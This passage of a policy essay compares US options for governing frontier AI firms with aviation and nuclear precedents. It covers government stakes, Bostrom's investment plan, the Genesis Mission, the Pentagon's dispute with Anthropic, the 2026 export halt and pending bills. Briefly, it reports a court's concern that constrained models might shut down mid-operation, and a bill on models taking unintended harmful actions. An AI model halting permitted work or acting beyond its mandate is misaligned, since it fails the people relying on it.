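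This system depends heavily on the government being the main buyer. AI companies have millions of other customers, so the government would have to rely more on legal powers than on its budget. Another objection is that no single step looks like a takeover, so Congress may never debate or vote on the arrangement as a whole.

Thierer cites reports that senior officials have held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares in them or a part of their profits. The government has already negotiated a stake in connection with Westinghouse's reactors. A government that both regulated and partly owned an AI company would have a financial reason to be lenient on safety, a conflict much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

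### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes keeping AI development in private companies but encouraging people and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China, to buy shares. The host government would regulate safety and promise not to confiscate the companies. Foreign investors would profit if an American company succeeded, so they would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

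Bostrom claims that this would be fairer than an American national project and supports the claim with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything). If a share *p* of the world's people owned the project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so

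1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

Bostrom estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

The comparison leaves out that shareholders have votes in proportion to their money, whereas in a democratic national project a poor American would have the same vote as a rich one. Bostrom's plan could concentrate power even further, because it allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes each. If founders owned 1% of a company through such shares and other investors owned 99% through shares with one vote each, the founders would control 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the 1,000-vote figure only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread.

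The harder problem is making the government's promise credible, because the state would be more tempted to take control as AI became more valuable or dangerous. Bostrom suggests that companies keep data centres abroad, or give several countries the joint power to switch off American ones. These measures would reassure investors, but the government might see them as a reason to step in sooner.

Comsat is a closer precedent than Intelsat for Bostrom's plan because private investors owned it. But its founding law let the President appoint some of its directors, while Bostrom wants legal barriers between the company and the state.

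### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Members of the administration compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme (McKenzie, 2025).

The mission is to use AI to speed up science. According to the Federal Register (2025), the government will build an AI platform on its own scientific data, train models for research, and create AI agents that test hypotheses. National laboratories, universities and companies will take part. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is in charge of carrying it out, and the order names six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, according to Tech Policy Press.

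The government's role here is to provide shared facilities, as the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics did with its wind tunnels. The government owns the laboratories and contractors run nearly all of them, an arrangement that dates from the Manhattan Project.

The comparison with Apollo is less convincing because success would be harder to verify than a Moon landing. The Department of Energy (2025) hopes to double the productivity and influence of American research in ten years, but people could argue for years about whether it had met that target.

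### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of later events, citing the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove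 Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too risky to use and essential.

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

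According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

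The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and customers have long argued with suppliers over terms. Firms that refused the terms, as several did over patents in 1940 and L3Harris did over fixed prices, normally lost only the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, many times the value of its contract, so the Pentagon's power over the company came more from the designation's effect on other customers than from the Pentagon's own spending.

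The main point of the dispute has no precedent in aviation or nuclear weapons, because the Pentagon was trying to buy a product that its maker could still partly control. An AI developer can limit uses by contract and also train its model to refuse some requests. Boeing could not restrict which missions a bomber flew once the Air Force owned it, and DuPont had no say over how the Army used plutonium.

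### Early access and export controls

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could share a covered model with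 a foreign government.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order created the basis of a workable system but should have made it compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models strengthened Heath's criticism, because a company cannot safely treat a government's request as voluntary when that government can take its products off the market.

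Under the AI framework, the government plays the historical role of a regulator. Like the FAA, it checks a product before sale and can withdraw it later, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. But the FAA has a safety law and published standards, so a manufacturer knows what it must prove. The secrecy of the AI framework is more like that of the Atomic Energy Commission's early years, when outsiders could not see the information they needed to challenge a decision.

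Export controls on encryption are the nearest precedent for the action of 12 June. The government could stop the use of Mythos and Fable more easily than the spread of encryption software, because customers accessed the models through Anthropic's service. There is no close precedent in nuclear, space or aviation history for using export law to take a civilian product away from people who already relied on it.

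### The bills before Congress

A law could address both criticisms of the June order by making the checks compulsory and setting out how officials must decide. By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

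Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much as a reactor needs a licence to operate. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as NASA placed inspectors in its contractors' factories.

In 1926, Congress made the Commerce Department responsible for both promoting and regulating aviation, then a new industry. An AI regulator in the department could face the same conflict between promotion and safety, even if the law creating it mentioned only safety, because it would work beside officials whose job is to promote American business.

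The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The Price–Anderson Act does nearly the opposite by capping liability for reactor accidents. AI companies, unlike the reactor manufacturers of 1957, are already selling without such a cap, so Congress has less reason to offer them one.

The same draft would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The Atomic Energy Commission never imposed a comparable limit in the 1960s, when utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any in operation. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the computing power used for the largest models keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase eightfold in that time.
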